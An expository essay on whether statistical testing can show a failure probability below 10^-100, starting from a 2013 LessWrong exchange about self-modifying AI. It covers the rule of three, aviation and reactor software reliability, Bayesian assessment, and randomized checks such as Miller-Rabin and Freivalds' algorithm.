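# Can testing show that a failure probability is below 10^-100?

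## The question and where it came from

Engineers often estimate how reliable a system is by running it many times and counting the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, which may never occur during testing. In June 2013, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, wrote that statistical tests can show that the probability of a failure is below 10^-100. Another participant replied that for most problems this would take about 10^100 tests, and that even then the result would hold only if the tests matched real use exactly.

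They were discussing AI systems that rewrite their own code, but their dispute was mostly over what a finite number of observations can establish about anything. Each was partly right. Some mathematical procedures reach a failure probability of 10^-100 after a few hundred trials, but no feasible amount of testing comes close to showing this for a system that the tester knows only through its test results.

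### The statistical terms

A *distribution* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For a fair die, it lists six faces, each with probability 1/6. For software, the outcomes of interest are the inputs it receives. The test distribution gives the probability of each input during testing, and the deployment distribution gives the same for real use.

The *failure probability* of a system is the chance that it fails on one input, or on one step, drawn from a stated distribution. If a six counts as a failure, a fair die has a failure probability of 1/6. The probability depends on the distribution as well as the system. For example, a program that crashes only when someone divides by zero has a higher failure probability with careless users than with careful ones.

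Two events are *independent* if learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the chance of two heads is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Trials are *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d., when they don't influence one another and all have the same distribution. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d. If someone swaps in a loaded die halfway through, the rolls are still independent but no longer identically distributed, and the early rolls become a poor guide to the later ones.

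Coin tosses can illustrate *conditional independence*. Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The tosses are independent given which coin it is, but not for an onlooker who doesn't know. The onlooker should give the first toss a 3/4 chance of heads. If it comes up heads, the two-headed coin becomes more likely than the fair one, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 5/6.

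*Confidence* is a property of the testing procedure, not the system, and measures how rarely the procedure would give a false bound. Suppose a six counts as a failure, and a tester rolls a die 100 times and, if no six appears, announces that the failure probability is below 1/20. If that probability were really 1/20 or more, the chance of rolling no six, and so announcing a false bound, would be at most 0.6%, because 0.95^100 is about 0.006. With 200 rolls the maximum chance of a false bound drops to about 0.0035%, but the bound is still 1/20. Much of the difficulty in the 2013 exchange arises because "10^-100" can refer to either the bound or the chance that it is false.

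### The size of 10^-100

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so the chance of picking one particular atom at random is about 10^-80. A probability of 10^-100 is roughly the chance of picking that atom and also guessing a string of twenty random digits on the first try.

Running 10^100 tests is impossible. The universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. If every atom in it had run one test per second from the beginning, the total would be about 4 × 10^97, which is too small by a factor of 250.

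Probabilities this small are nevertheless easy to produce. Tossing a fair coin 332 times gives a sequence of heads and tails that had a probability of about 10^-100. That number comes from multiplying 1/2 by itself for all 332 tosses, which is valid because the tosses are independent. Nobody could arrive at it by counting how often the sequence comes up.

### The exchange of 2013

The question was prompted by a draft paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done the research with Marcello Herreshoff, announced the paper on LessWrong in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent is a decision-making system that approves building successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations like tiles across a floor. Self-modification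 is a special case in which the agent builds an altered copy of itself and lets the copy take over.

Such an agent needs some reason to trust its successor. In a purely logical setting, according to LessWrong's reference entry *Tiling Agents*, that reason is a formal proof that whatever its successors conclude will be true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent cannot straightforwardly prove this about a successor that reasons from the same axioms. The draft paper was largely about this "Löbian obstacle" and partial ways around it.

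Yudkowsky was interested in proof because he worried that each self-modification might bring a new chance of catastrophe, and even small chances build up over a long series. Proofs avoid this problem if their axioms are true, because each further theorem then adds no significant new risk. Theorems that rest on a false axiom all share that one fault. A participant in a related thread proposed controlling the build-up of risk with martingales, a tool from probability theory. Yudkowsky also thought that logic suited the setting, because early self-modification would take place inside a computer chip, which is highly deterministic. He disclaimed any hope of absolute safety, and he recommended something like proof only for certain kinds of modification at some stages of development.

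He wrote that statistical testing was unsuitable for modifications that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals. His example was an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many variants of a solution and keeps the ones with the best average score on a set of test problems. An average can favor a dangerous variant because a catastrophe lowers the total score by only one point. Suppose a new variant scores 1 on every problem except one in a million, where it causes a catastrophe and scores 0. Its average of 0.999999 ranks it above an older variant that never causes a catastrophe but averages 0.99 because it does slightly less well on ordinary problems.

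A commenter found the remark about testing confusing. Many statistical methods, the commenter wrote, output what are essentially proofs, for instance that the "probability of a failure existing" is at most 10^-100. Why would that not be sufficient? The commenter also wanted to know how the Löbian obstacle bears on statistical learning, which seemed the best guess at what an AI paradigm would look like. (The guess was a good one.)

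The objector's wording can be read in two ways. It could be about whether a failure exists, meaning whether any input breaks the system, or about how often the system fails. The participant who replied, called the respondent from here on, read it the second way.

The respondent began by conceding that bounds like 10^-100 do occur in mathematics, where each of many independent trials has a 50% chance of revealing that an object lacks some property. The bag with two coins, one fair and one two-headed, is a simple example. Tossing the fair coin has a 50% chance of showing tails each time, so the chance that it shows 333 heads in a row is 2^-333, or about 6 × 10^-101, and 333 tosses are enough to test whether a coin is two-headed. The 10^-100 here is a confidence, meaning the chance that the test would accept a fair coin as two-headed.

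The calculation depends on knowing what was in the bag. If it had also held a third coin that lands tails once in 10^100 tosses, 333 heads would not have helped rule that coin out. In the mathematical cases, unlike most practical ones, a theorem excludes the equivalent of a third coin. Such a theorem, called a *detection lemma*, guarantees that random checks expose any faulty object at least a fixed share of the time.

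Generic optimization problems have no detection lemma. The respondent argued that for these problems, no one can rule out a blow-up with probability above 10^-100 without testing the candidate on 10^100 occasions. (The comment actually says "10^100 probability", an obvious slip, since no probability exceeds 1.) The reasoning is the same as with the third coin. A fault that occurs once in 10^90 inputs will almost certainly not appear in a million tests, or even a trillion, so the tester will almost certainly see the same results whether or not the fault exists.

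The respondent then wrote that even 10^100 clean tests support a guarantee only as strong as the belief that they came from exactly the distribution of real-world contexts, "down to the 100th decimal place". Arithmetic mostly supports this. If some kind of input never occurs in testing, turns up in deployment with probability 10^-30, and always makes the system fail, every test can pass even though the true failure probability is at least 10^-30, which is 10^70 times the announced bound. No one could detect a discrepancy of 10^-30 between two distributions by looking at data. The match doesn't have to be exact, though, because the problem comes from inputs that testing leaves out or makes far too rare. If no input is more than twice as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure probability can at most double.

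One of the others who joined the discussion questioned whether 10^-100 was even small enough, and offered a half-joking estimate in which 1% of the universe's roughly 10^80 atoms are turned into computing matter that thinks as efficiently, atom for atom, as people do. A human body has about 10^28 atoms, and the roughly 10^10 humans who have existed might be expected to produce about one invention on the scale of human-level AI between them. The converted matter would then produce 10^(80 − 2 − 28 − 10) = 10^40 such inventions. At a risk of 10^-100 each, the total risk would be 10^-60. The same person remarked, more practically, that a deterministic theorem prover running on the hardware of the day would go wrong with a probability far above 10^-100. If that is right, which seems hard to dispute, proofs run on real machines also miss the standard.

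Someone, presumably the original objector, replied that the 100 could easily become a 400. This is true of the two coins, where it takes only 1,329 heads in a row instead of 333. But for a black box, which the tester can run but not look inside, the same change multiplies the number of tests by 10^300.

The objector gave the respondent a two-part answer. One part was that everything depends on the guarantee wanted. A statistician can say, with a chance of error as small as 10^-100, that two quantities differ in mean by at most 0.01, without needing 10^100 samples, provided that the samples are independent or nearly so. This is correct. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the requirement at about 4.6 million pairs of measurements for estimating the difference to within 0.01, if each measurement lies between 0 and 1. But 10^-100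 is now the chance that the bound is false, and the bound itself is only 0.01. A modification that causes a disaster once in a thousand uses, with each disaster lowering the measurement by one point, would shift the mean by 0.001 and pass, so this reply does little to answer Yudkowsky's worry about averages.

The other, stronger part of the objection was about structure. The objector granted that a tester probably cannot do better than the number of samples allows on a completely unstructured problem. But nobody can prove anything about such a problem either, so it gives no reason to prefer proof to statistics. And if self-modification has enough mathematical structure to support strong theorems, it would be strange if a statistical method could not exploit any of it. The objector did not name a feature of a self-modifying program that could be used the way the 50% chance of tails is used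 for coin flips.

In the last comment, the respondent accepted the principle, saying that any statistical method "whose assumptions are true" would do if it brought the conditionally independent part of the risk down to 10^-100 for each self-modification. That part is the new chance of failure that each modification adds, beyond any fault that all of them share. The respondent expected the difficulty to be finding a method whose assumptions are true. The only way the respondent knew to reach such a low probability was to start from transistors that each fail very rarely and prove that the program as a whole still works if any one instruction goes wrong, and the respondent asked how else anyone would do it. This approach combines statistics with proof, because a transistor's failure rate has to be measured.

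By this point the two were closer in their views than their opening comments suggest. They agreed that black-box testing alone cannot establish a bound of 10^-100, and that extra structure sometimes makes it possible. More specific questions remained open. How many trials does it take to bound a failure probability when the tester has only the results to go on? What kinds of structure reduce that number, and how could a tester know that a real system has them? Which distribution must the test inputs come from for the bound to hold in use?

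## What a run of tests without failure proves

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. A tester who sees n tests without a failure can therefore rule out any p that would have made that result very unlikely. At 95% confidence, these are the values of p for which (1 − p)^n is below 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So n tests without a failure show, with about 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 10^-100 takes about 3 × 10^100. The respondent's figure of 10^100 is about a third of that.

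The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. In general, a tester who accepts a chance α of announcing a false bound needs about ln(1/α)/p tests without failure, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Bound on the failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Tests for a 10^-100 chance of a false bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 230,000 |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 2.3 million |
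| 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^11 |
| 10^-100 | 3 × 10^100 | 4.6 × 10^100 | 2.3 × 10^102 |

Reducing the chance of error in a bound on the failure probability from 5% to 10^-100 takes only 77 times as many tests. Lowering the bound itself takes ten times as many tests for each factor of ten. Someone with a million clean results can truthfully cite 10^-100, but only as the chance of error in a bound of about 1 in 4,300.

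Confidence also differs from the probability that an announced bound is true. Imagine 1,000 candidate programs, of which 10 never fail and 990 fail once in 1,000 uses on average, and a tester who gives each one 3,000 tests. All 10 perfect programs pass. Each flawed program has a 5% chance of passing, so about 49 of them pass too. The tester announces "below 1 in 1,000" for about 59 programs and is wrong about 49 of them. The procedure rejects 95% of flawed programs, as intended, but most of the programs that pass are flawed because nearly all the candidates were. An evolutionary algorithm like the one in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* could easily put a tester in this position, because it tests so many variants.

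### Why a better analysis would not help

For black-box testing, there is a short proof that statistical methods more sophisticated than the rule of three can't draw a stronger conclusion from the same results.

Suppose system A never fails and system B fails each test independently with probability p. After n tests, A's record is n passes. B's record is the same unless B fails at least once, which has probability at most np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Any method of analysis bases its verdict on the record of passes and failures, so it cannot distinguish the systems when their records are the same. If it approves A with probability s, it must therefore approve B with probability at least s − np.

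Now suppose B fails once in 10^90 uses, 10^10 times more often than a bound of 10^-100 allows, and the tester runs a trillion tests. Then np is 10^-78. A method that approves the perfect system 99% of the time will approve B just as often, to within 10^-78.

The same reasoning shows that the rule of three is close to the best possible. A method can approve A at least 95% of the time and B at most 5% of the time only if (1 − p)^n is at most 5/95, which requires about 2.9/p tests.

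Picking the inputs by hand doesn't help either, unless the tester has some idea where the faults are. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and a fraction p of them, scattered at random, cause a failure. The chance that at least one of the n inputs the tester picks causes a failure is at most np, even if each choice depends on the earlier results.

The one exception to this proof is testing every possible input. A deterministic program whose only input is a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and someone who has tried them all without a failure knows that the program doesn't fail. This rarely helps, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input. An input of 42 bytes, less than a line of text, has more than 10^100 possible values.

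### Averages

The figure of 4.6 million pairs for the objector's example, a difference between two means, comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent measurements that all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.01, this bound falls to 10^-100 at about 1.15 million measurements. The difference between two such measurements lies between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide. The required number grows with the square of the range, so the example needs four times as many pairs.

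If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, a test result is a measurement between 0 and 1 whose mean is the failure probability, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to failures too. But it isn't much use for rare ones. With 1.15 million tests, it estimates the failure probability to within 0.01, with a 10^-100 chance of error. If all those tests passed, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 0.0002 with the same chance of error, which is 50 times tighter. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it has to allow for measurements that vary a lot, and the results of a nearly perfect system hardly vary. Using it to estimate a failure probability to within 10^-100 would take about 10^202 tests.

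### Aircraft and reactors

Engineers had encountered this limit long before 2013, at probabilities far higher than 10^-100. US aviation guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, converted this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10^7 hours. If the aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, each of those hundred failures must have a probability of at most about 10^-9 per hour.

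By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a requirement of 10^-9 per ten-hour flight. They calculated the expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets this requirement. It is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. For 10^-9 per hour, which is ten times less strict, each of these times is a tenth as long.

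Stopping at the first failure is also a poor test. If the tester sets the pass mark to reject a good system 5% of the time, a system ten times worse than the requirement passes more than half the time. Butler and Finelli calculated that cutting the worse system's chance of passing to about 1% means waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

These times depend on how often the system has to act. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so it can be allowed to fail on only about 3 in 10^15. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years for that program and 16 days for a system that handles one input a month. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can choose to make a flight-control system slow, and that slower systems usually take longer to process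 each input.

Testing usually happens alongside debugging, so the full history of bugs found and fixed might provide more evidence than the last clean run. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability had fallen from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the flight requirement. By this estimate, developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and just finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues through more than ten orders of magnitude in which nobody has observed it.

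Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduced data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Any one of these faults hardly matters, but a system may have a great many of them. Littlewood also gave figures for a military-style command and control program. To reach an estimated average of 289 seconds between failures, the developers had to run it for 22 times that long. To reach 1,054 seconds, they had to run it for 70 times that long.

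Testing can show that software meets more modest requirements. Littlewood's example was the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in an emergency. The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. The experts who assessed the software before licensing thought their evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, which was enough for the plant's safety case. Extensive statistical testing followed the license.

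Rushby put the practical limit of such testing at a failure probability of about 10^-4. Fast, cheap tests can lower this limit, but only in proportion to the number of tests run. A trillion tests without a failure would give a bound of 3 × 10^-12, which is more than 88 orders of magnitude above 10^-100.

### Starting from a prior belief

So far the tester has assumed only that the tests are i.i.d. A Bayesian tester also starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the failure probability, and updates it as results come in. The tester can base the prior on experience with similar systems, the quality of the development work, or a mathematical analysis of the code.

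Without prior knowledge of the system, the Bayesian approach does about as badly as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, modeled an observer who starts out ignorant and watches a system run for t hours without failing. This observer should give it a 50% chance of lasting another t hours. To give it even odds of lasting another 10^9 hours, the observer must already have watched it run for 10^9 hours without failing.

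A more optimistic prior allows for the possibility that the system is perfect. Let q be the prior probability that it is imperfect, and suppose that an imperfect system's failure probability x is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The chance that an imperfect system passes n tests is the average of (1 − x)^n over all values of x, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that it passes n tests and then fails the next one is the average of x(1 − x)^n, which is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). A perfect system always passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a failure on the next test, given n clean ones, is

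[q / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 − q + q/(n + 1)],

or about q/n² when q is small.

If a system starts with an even chance of being perfect, its chance of failing the next test falls much faster than 3/n, where n is the number of clean tests so far. After a million clean tests, that chance is down to 10^-12. One factor of a million comes from the system probably being perfect, since an imperfect one would probably have failed by now. The other comes from the fact that an imperfect system that has passed a million tests must fail rarely.

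But to reach 10^-100 with a million tests, q must be about 10^-88, which means the tester must be that sure the system is perfect before the first test. Testing contributes only 12 of the 100 orders of magnitude.

It is hard to see what could justify such a prior. The record of the method that produced the system might help. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded all n times it was used. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should give its next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. For the chance of an unsuccessful product to fall to 10^-88, the method would need to have produced about 10^88 perfect systems, or 100 million for every atom in the observable universe.

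Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence on the prior at much lower levels of reliability. They asked what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of surviving for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer had to start with a 45.8% chance that it would, and the testing raised that to 50%.

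Even the 12 orders of magnitude that testing contributed above depend on the arbitrary assumption that, for an imperfect system, every x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This implies that most imperfect systems fail often, and that only one in a million has a failure probability below 10^-6. But careful engineers remove the frequent failures first, so the remaining faults probably cause failures only rarely.

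*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids arbitrary choices like this. The assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, such as a 50% chance of perfection, and then finds the prior consistent with them that gives the worst result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general formula for the worst case. For the system with a 50% chance of being perfect, the formula puts all of the other 50% on a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million, just low enough for the fault to have a fair chance of escaping a million tests. The chance of failure on the next test is then 2.8 × 10^-7 instead of 10^-12. To reach 10^-100 in this worst case, q would have to be below about 3 × 10^-94.

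Salako and Muhammad also compared the two approaches for a more ordinary claim, a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 uses without a failure. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. Another assessor might keep only the total probability which that prior puts below 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, and above 10^-4. Under the worst prior that fits those three numbers, this assessor needs 46,861 tests without a failure, about ten times as many.

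Testers also need to decide what to do after a failure. In 2000, Littlewood advised fixing the fault, treating the result as a new program and restarting the count from zero. Salako and Muhammad cited earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. The total for the first assessor then rises from 4,602 tests to 9,229, including the one failure. If an assessor's only stated belief is that the system has some chance of being perfect, a single failure rules out perfection. The worst remaining prior then has the system failing almost every time, so no number of later successes can support the claim.

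Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to use a failure log conservatively can still get a dangerously optimistic result if the log records that a failure happened but not which kind. Their paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), considers software that decides whether a self-driving car should brake or take some other safety action. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should.

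None of this work provides a way to show that a failure probability is below 10^-100. Salako and Muhammad (2025) acknowledged that demonstrating very high reliability is often infeasible, and that a conservative Bayesian claim about it depends strongly on the assessor's prior beliefs.

### The probability of perfection

The objector in 2013 asked about the "probability of a failure existing", which on one reading is the chance that the system is imperfect. Some reliability researchers think this is the better quantity to estimate for critical software. Rushby, who credited the idea to Littlewood, supported it by pointing out that the chance of failure on any one use can't exceed the chance that the system is imperfect, because a perfect system never fails and an imperfect one fails at most every time.

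An assessor who is 99% sure that a program is perfect can conclude only that it has at most a 1% chance of failing on a single use. That is a weak bound, but it stays at 1% however many times the program is used. By contrast, an imperfect system that fails independently with probability x on each use survives T uses with probability (1 − x)^T, which shrinks toward zero as T increases.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compared the two ways of reasoning over whole product lifetimes. In one of their examples, 400 airliners each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in total. If a critical system fails once in 10 million flights, the fleet has only a 70% chance of avoiding a failure. Showing by testing that this chance is at least 90% would take roughly 100 million test flights without a failure, nearly 30 times as many flights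 as the fleet will ever make. A 90% chance that the system is perfect would give the same assurance without any test flights.

The difficulty is getting to the 90%. Bertolino and Strigini thought such a claim plausible for a program that does something very simple, like comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, if people have checked it thoroughly. They thought the same when the claim covers only certain kinds of failure and a formal proof excludes them. They suggested estimating the probability from records of how often similar programs, or similar uses of formal proof, had turned out to be free of faults, but noted that nobody was collecting suitable statistics. They added that in most cases there would be too few similar programs to support a strong claim anyway.

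Tests are still worth running alongside such an argument, because a system that is very likely to be perfect could still fail often if it is not. Bertolino and Strigini mentioned the first version of the Space Shuttle software, in which a bug had a more than 1 in 100 chance of stopping the computers from synchronizing at startup. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have exposed it.

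Littlewood combined the two kinds of evidence for a complicated safety system with a simple backup. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, which testing can show, and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect backup always fails when the main system does, so the probability that both fail together is 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6. This is lower than anyone could realistically show by testing the pair. The multiplication is valid only if failures of the main system are independent of whether the backup is imperfect. Littlewood considered this more plausible than the usual assumption that two programs fail independently of each other.

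The probabilities of imperfection in these examples are 1% or 10%, based on judgment or on the record of a limited number of programs. Neither judgment nor such a record could plausibly support a figure like 10^-88.

### Doubts about independence

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are independent. Engineers have good reason to doubt this, since software failures often cluster when similar inputs arrive one after another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) worked out the worst case for an assessor who has some doubt about independence.

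Their model has two parameters: the failure probability x, and the chance λ that one failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals x, a failure doesn't make the next one more likely, and the tests are independent. If λ is 1, a system that fails once always fails afterwards. To keep the overall failure probability at x, a system that passes once must also always pass afterwards. The first result then determines all the others, so the chance of passing every test is 1 − x, however many tests there are. A system with a failure probability slightly above 1 in 10,000 would have an almost 99.99% chance of passing every test, and a tester would learn no more from a billion tests than from the first.

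Salako and Zhao applied this to three imaginary assessors who wanted to show that a reactor's protection system had a failure probability of at most 10^-4. Before testing, the assessors were between 60% and 83% confident that it did. Each allowed a 5% chance that successive results were positively correlated, meaning that passes tend to follow passes, and a 5% chance that they were negatively correlated. As the number of tests without failure grew, each assessor's worst-case confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would have with independent tests, then leveled off, and then fell toward zero.

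More successes made these assessors less confident because their priors gave no probability to a perfect system. Even a system that met the target had to have some small failure probability, so with independent tests it would eventually fail. As the run of passes grew, such a system became a worse explanation for it, while a bad system whose results were all stuck on "pass" explained it as well as ever. In practice, results could get stuck this way because the tests are all too easy or because the answer checker misses failures.

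Salako and Zhao proved that worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero for any assessor of this kind who gives positive correlation any chance. Doubts about negative correlation made no visible difference, since a system whose failures are evenly spread is unlikely to produce a long run without one. Their preliminary results suggested that the problem is much less severe if the assessor gives the software some chance of having no faults, presumably because an endless run of passes is at least as likely with a perfect system as with a broken test.

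## Mathematical cases where a few hundred trials are enough

For an unknown system, a run of 333 passes shows only that it fails on less than half of its inputs, with a 10^-100 chance of error. For some mathematical objects this is enough, because a theorem rules out every failure rate between zero and one half, so an object that fails less than half the time never fails.

In the general form of such a detection lemma, every faulty object fails at least a share δ of the possible checks, so it passes k independent random checks with probability at most (1 − δ)^k. Getting this below 10^-100 takes 333 checks if δ is 1/2, 167 if δ is 3/4, and 22,911 if δ is 1/100. The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure bound, but the tester only has to rule out failure rates of δ or more, instead of 10^-100 or more.

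### Testing whether a number is prime

Cryptographic software needs prime numbers hundreds of digits long, too long to test by trying every possible divisor. It usually relies on the Miller-Rabin test, which Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin randomized in 1980.

The test uses two facts about primes. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and the base a is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Also, if n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1. Since a^(n−1) is the square of a^((n−1)/2), the smaller power must leave remainder 1 or n − 1. If it leaves 1 and its exponent is still even, the same argument applies to the power with half that exponent, and so on until the exponent is odd or the remainder is n − 1. A number that breaks this pattern for even one base is composite, a product of smaller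 numbers.

For n = 91, n − 1 = 90 can be halved only once, giving the odd number 45. One round of the test picks a base a at random from 1 to 90 and computes the remainder when a^45 is divided by 91.

With a = 2, the test uses the remainder when 2^45 is divided by 91. Since 2^12 = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, 2^12 leaves remainder 1. So 2^45, which is (2^12)^3 × 2^9, leaves the same remainder as 2^9 = 512, which is 57. No prime could give 57, so 91 is composite. The test shows this without finding the factors, 7 and 13.

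The composite number 91 passes the test with a = 10. Since 1,000 = 11 × 91 − 1, 10^3 is equivalent to −1 modulo 91. Therefore 10^45 = (10^3)^15 is equivalent to (−1)^15 = −1 and leaves remainder 90, a result also possible for a prime.

The number 91 passes the test with 18 of the 90 possible bases. Doubling each of these bases and taking the remainder on division by 91 gives 18 different bases. The number fails with all of them, because (2a)^45 leaves remainder 57 or 34 whenever a^45 leaves 1 or 90. So if the number fails with one base, it must fail with at least as many bases as it passes with. Louis Monier and Rabin proved a stronger result: every odd composite passes with at most a quarter of the bases. The probability that an odd composite passes 167 rounds, each with a random base, is therefore at most 4^-167, or about 3 × 10^-101.

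A simpler test would check only Fermat's theorem, that a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. This test resembles Miller-Rabin but has no detection lemma, because some composites, called Carmichael numbers, satisfy the theorem for every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If a Carmichael number has three prime factors, each near 10^100, a random base exposes it with probability about 3 × 10^-100. It is a real example of the third coin in the bag, which almost never lands tails. Running the two tests would not reveal that only Miller-Rabin has a detection lemma.

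### Checking a matrix product

Suppose a computer returns a matrix C, a table with n rows and n columns, as the product of two matrices A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the answer without multiplying A and B again. The checker tosses a coin n times to get a list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so the three multiplications take about 3n².

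If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. When row i is multiplied by r, that entry contributes to the sum only if the jth coin came up 1. Changing that coin alone changes the sum, so the sum can't be zero for both values of the coin. Any sequence of coin tosses that misses the error therefore becomes one that detects it when the jth coin is changed, so at least half of all sequences detect a wrong product. Repeating the check 333 times reduces the chance of accepting a wrong product to below 10^-100. Six repetitions are enough if each entry of r is drawn from 2^64 integers instead of two, because with the other entries fixed, at most one value of the jth entry makes the sum zero.

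Recomputing the product the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method that needs only about n^(9/4). *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, along with a formal version of the result for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, which would have made recomputing almost as fast as checking (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). With an exponent of 9/4, checking remains faster for large matrices, by a factor that grows like n^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 10 for a matrix with 10,000 rows. The practical saving is much larger, because ordinary software uses methods with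 exponents closer to 3.

### Comparing polynomials

The Schwartz-Zippel lemma can reduce the number of trials to one. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. The lemma extends this to any number of variables. If each variable gets an independent random value from a set of S numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero with probability at most d/S.

Suppose someone claims that a short formula of degree 1,000 equals the product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₁₀₀₀ + y₁₀₀₀). Multiplying out the brackets would give 2^1000 terms, too many to write down. Instead, a checker can give each variable a random whole number below 10^103 and calculate both sides exactly. If the two sides are different polynomials, their values match with probability at most 1,000/10^103 = 10^-100.

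### From most inputs to any input

The tests so far apply to a number, a matrix or a formula. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to test a program that the tester can run but not inspect, which is closer to the problem in the 2013 exchange.

Their best-known test is for linearity. Let f be a program that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. The program is linear if it reports whether some fixed set of positions contains an odd number of ones. For two strings x and y, the string x ⊕ y has a 1 exactly where they differ. Every linear function satisfies f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y). The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x ⊕ y, and checks this equation.

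A lemma shows that if the program's function f differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of inputs, a random check fails with probability at least δ. By the figure above, 22,911 checks without a failure show that the program agrees with some linear function L on more than 99% of inputs, with a 10^-100 chance of error. They can't show that it agrees on all inputs, because a program that is wrong on a single string would almost certainly pass.

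*Self-correction* deals with the remaining 1%. To find L(x), the user picks a random string r and computes f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r). If the program is right on both strings, this equals L(x), because the contributions of r cancel. Whatever x is, r and x ⊕ r are each uniformly random on their own, so the program is wrong on each with probability at most 1%, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2%. If the user repeats this 181 times with new random strings and takes the majority answer, the chance of error is below 10^-100, even if f(x) itself is wrong.

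A tester who knows which linear function the program should compute can also confirm that L is that function, by using self-correction to compute L on each of the n strings that contain a single 1.

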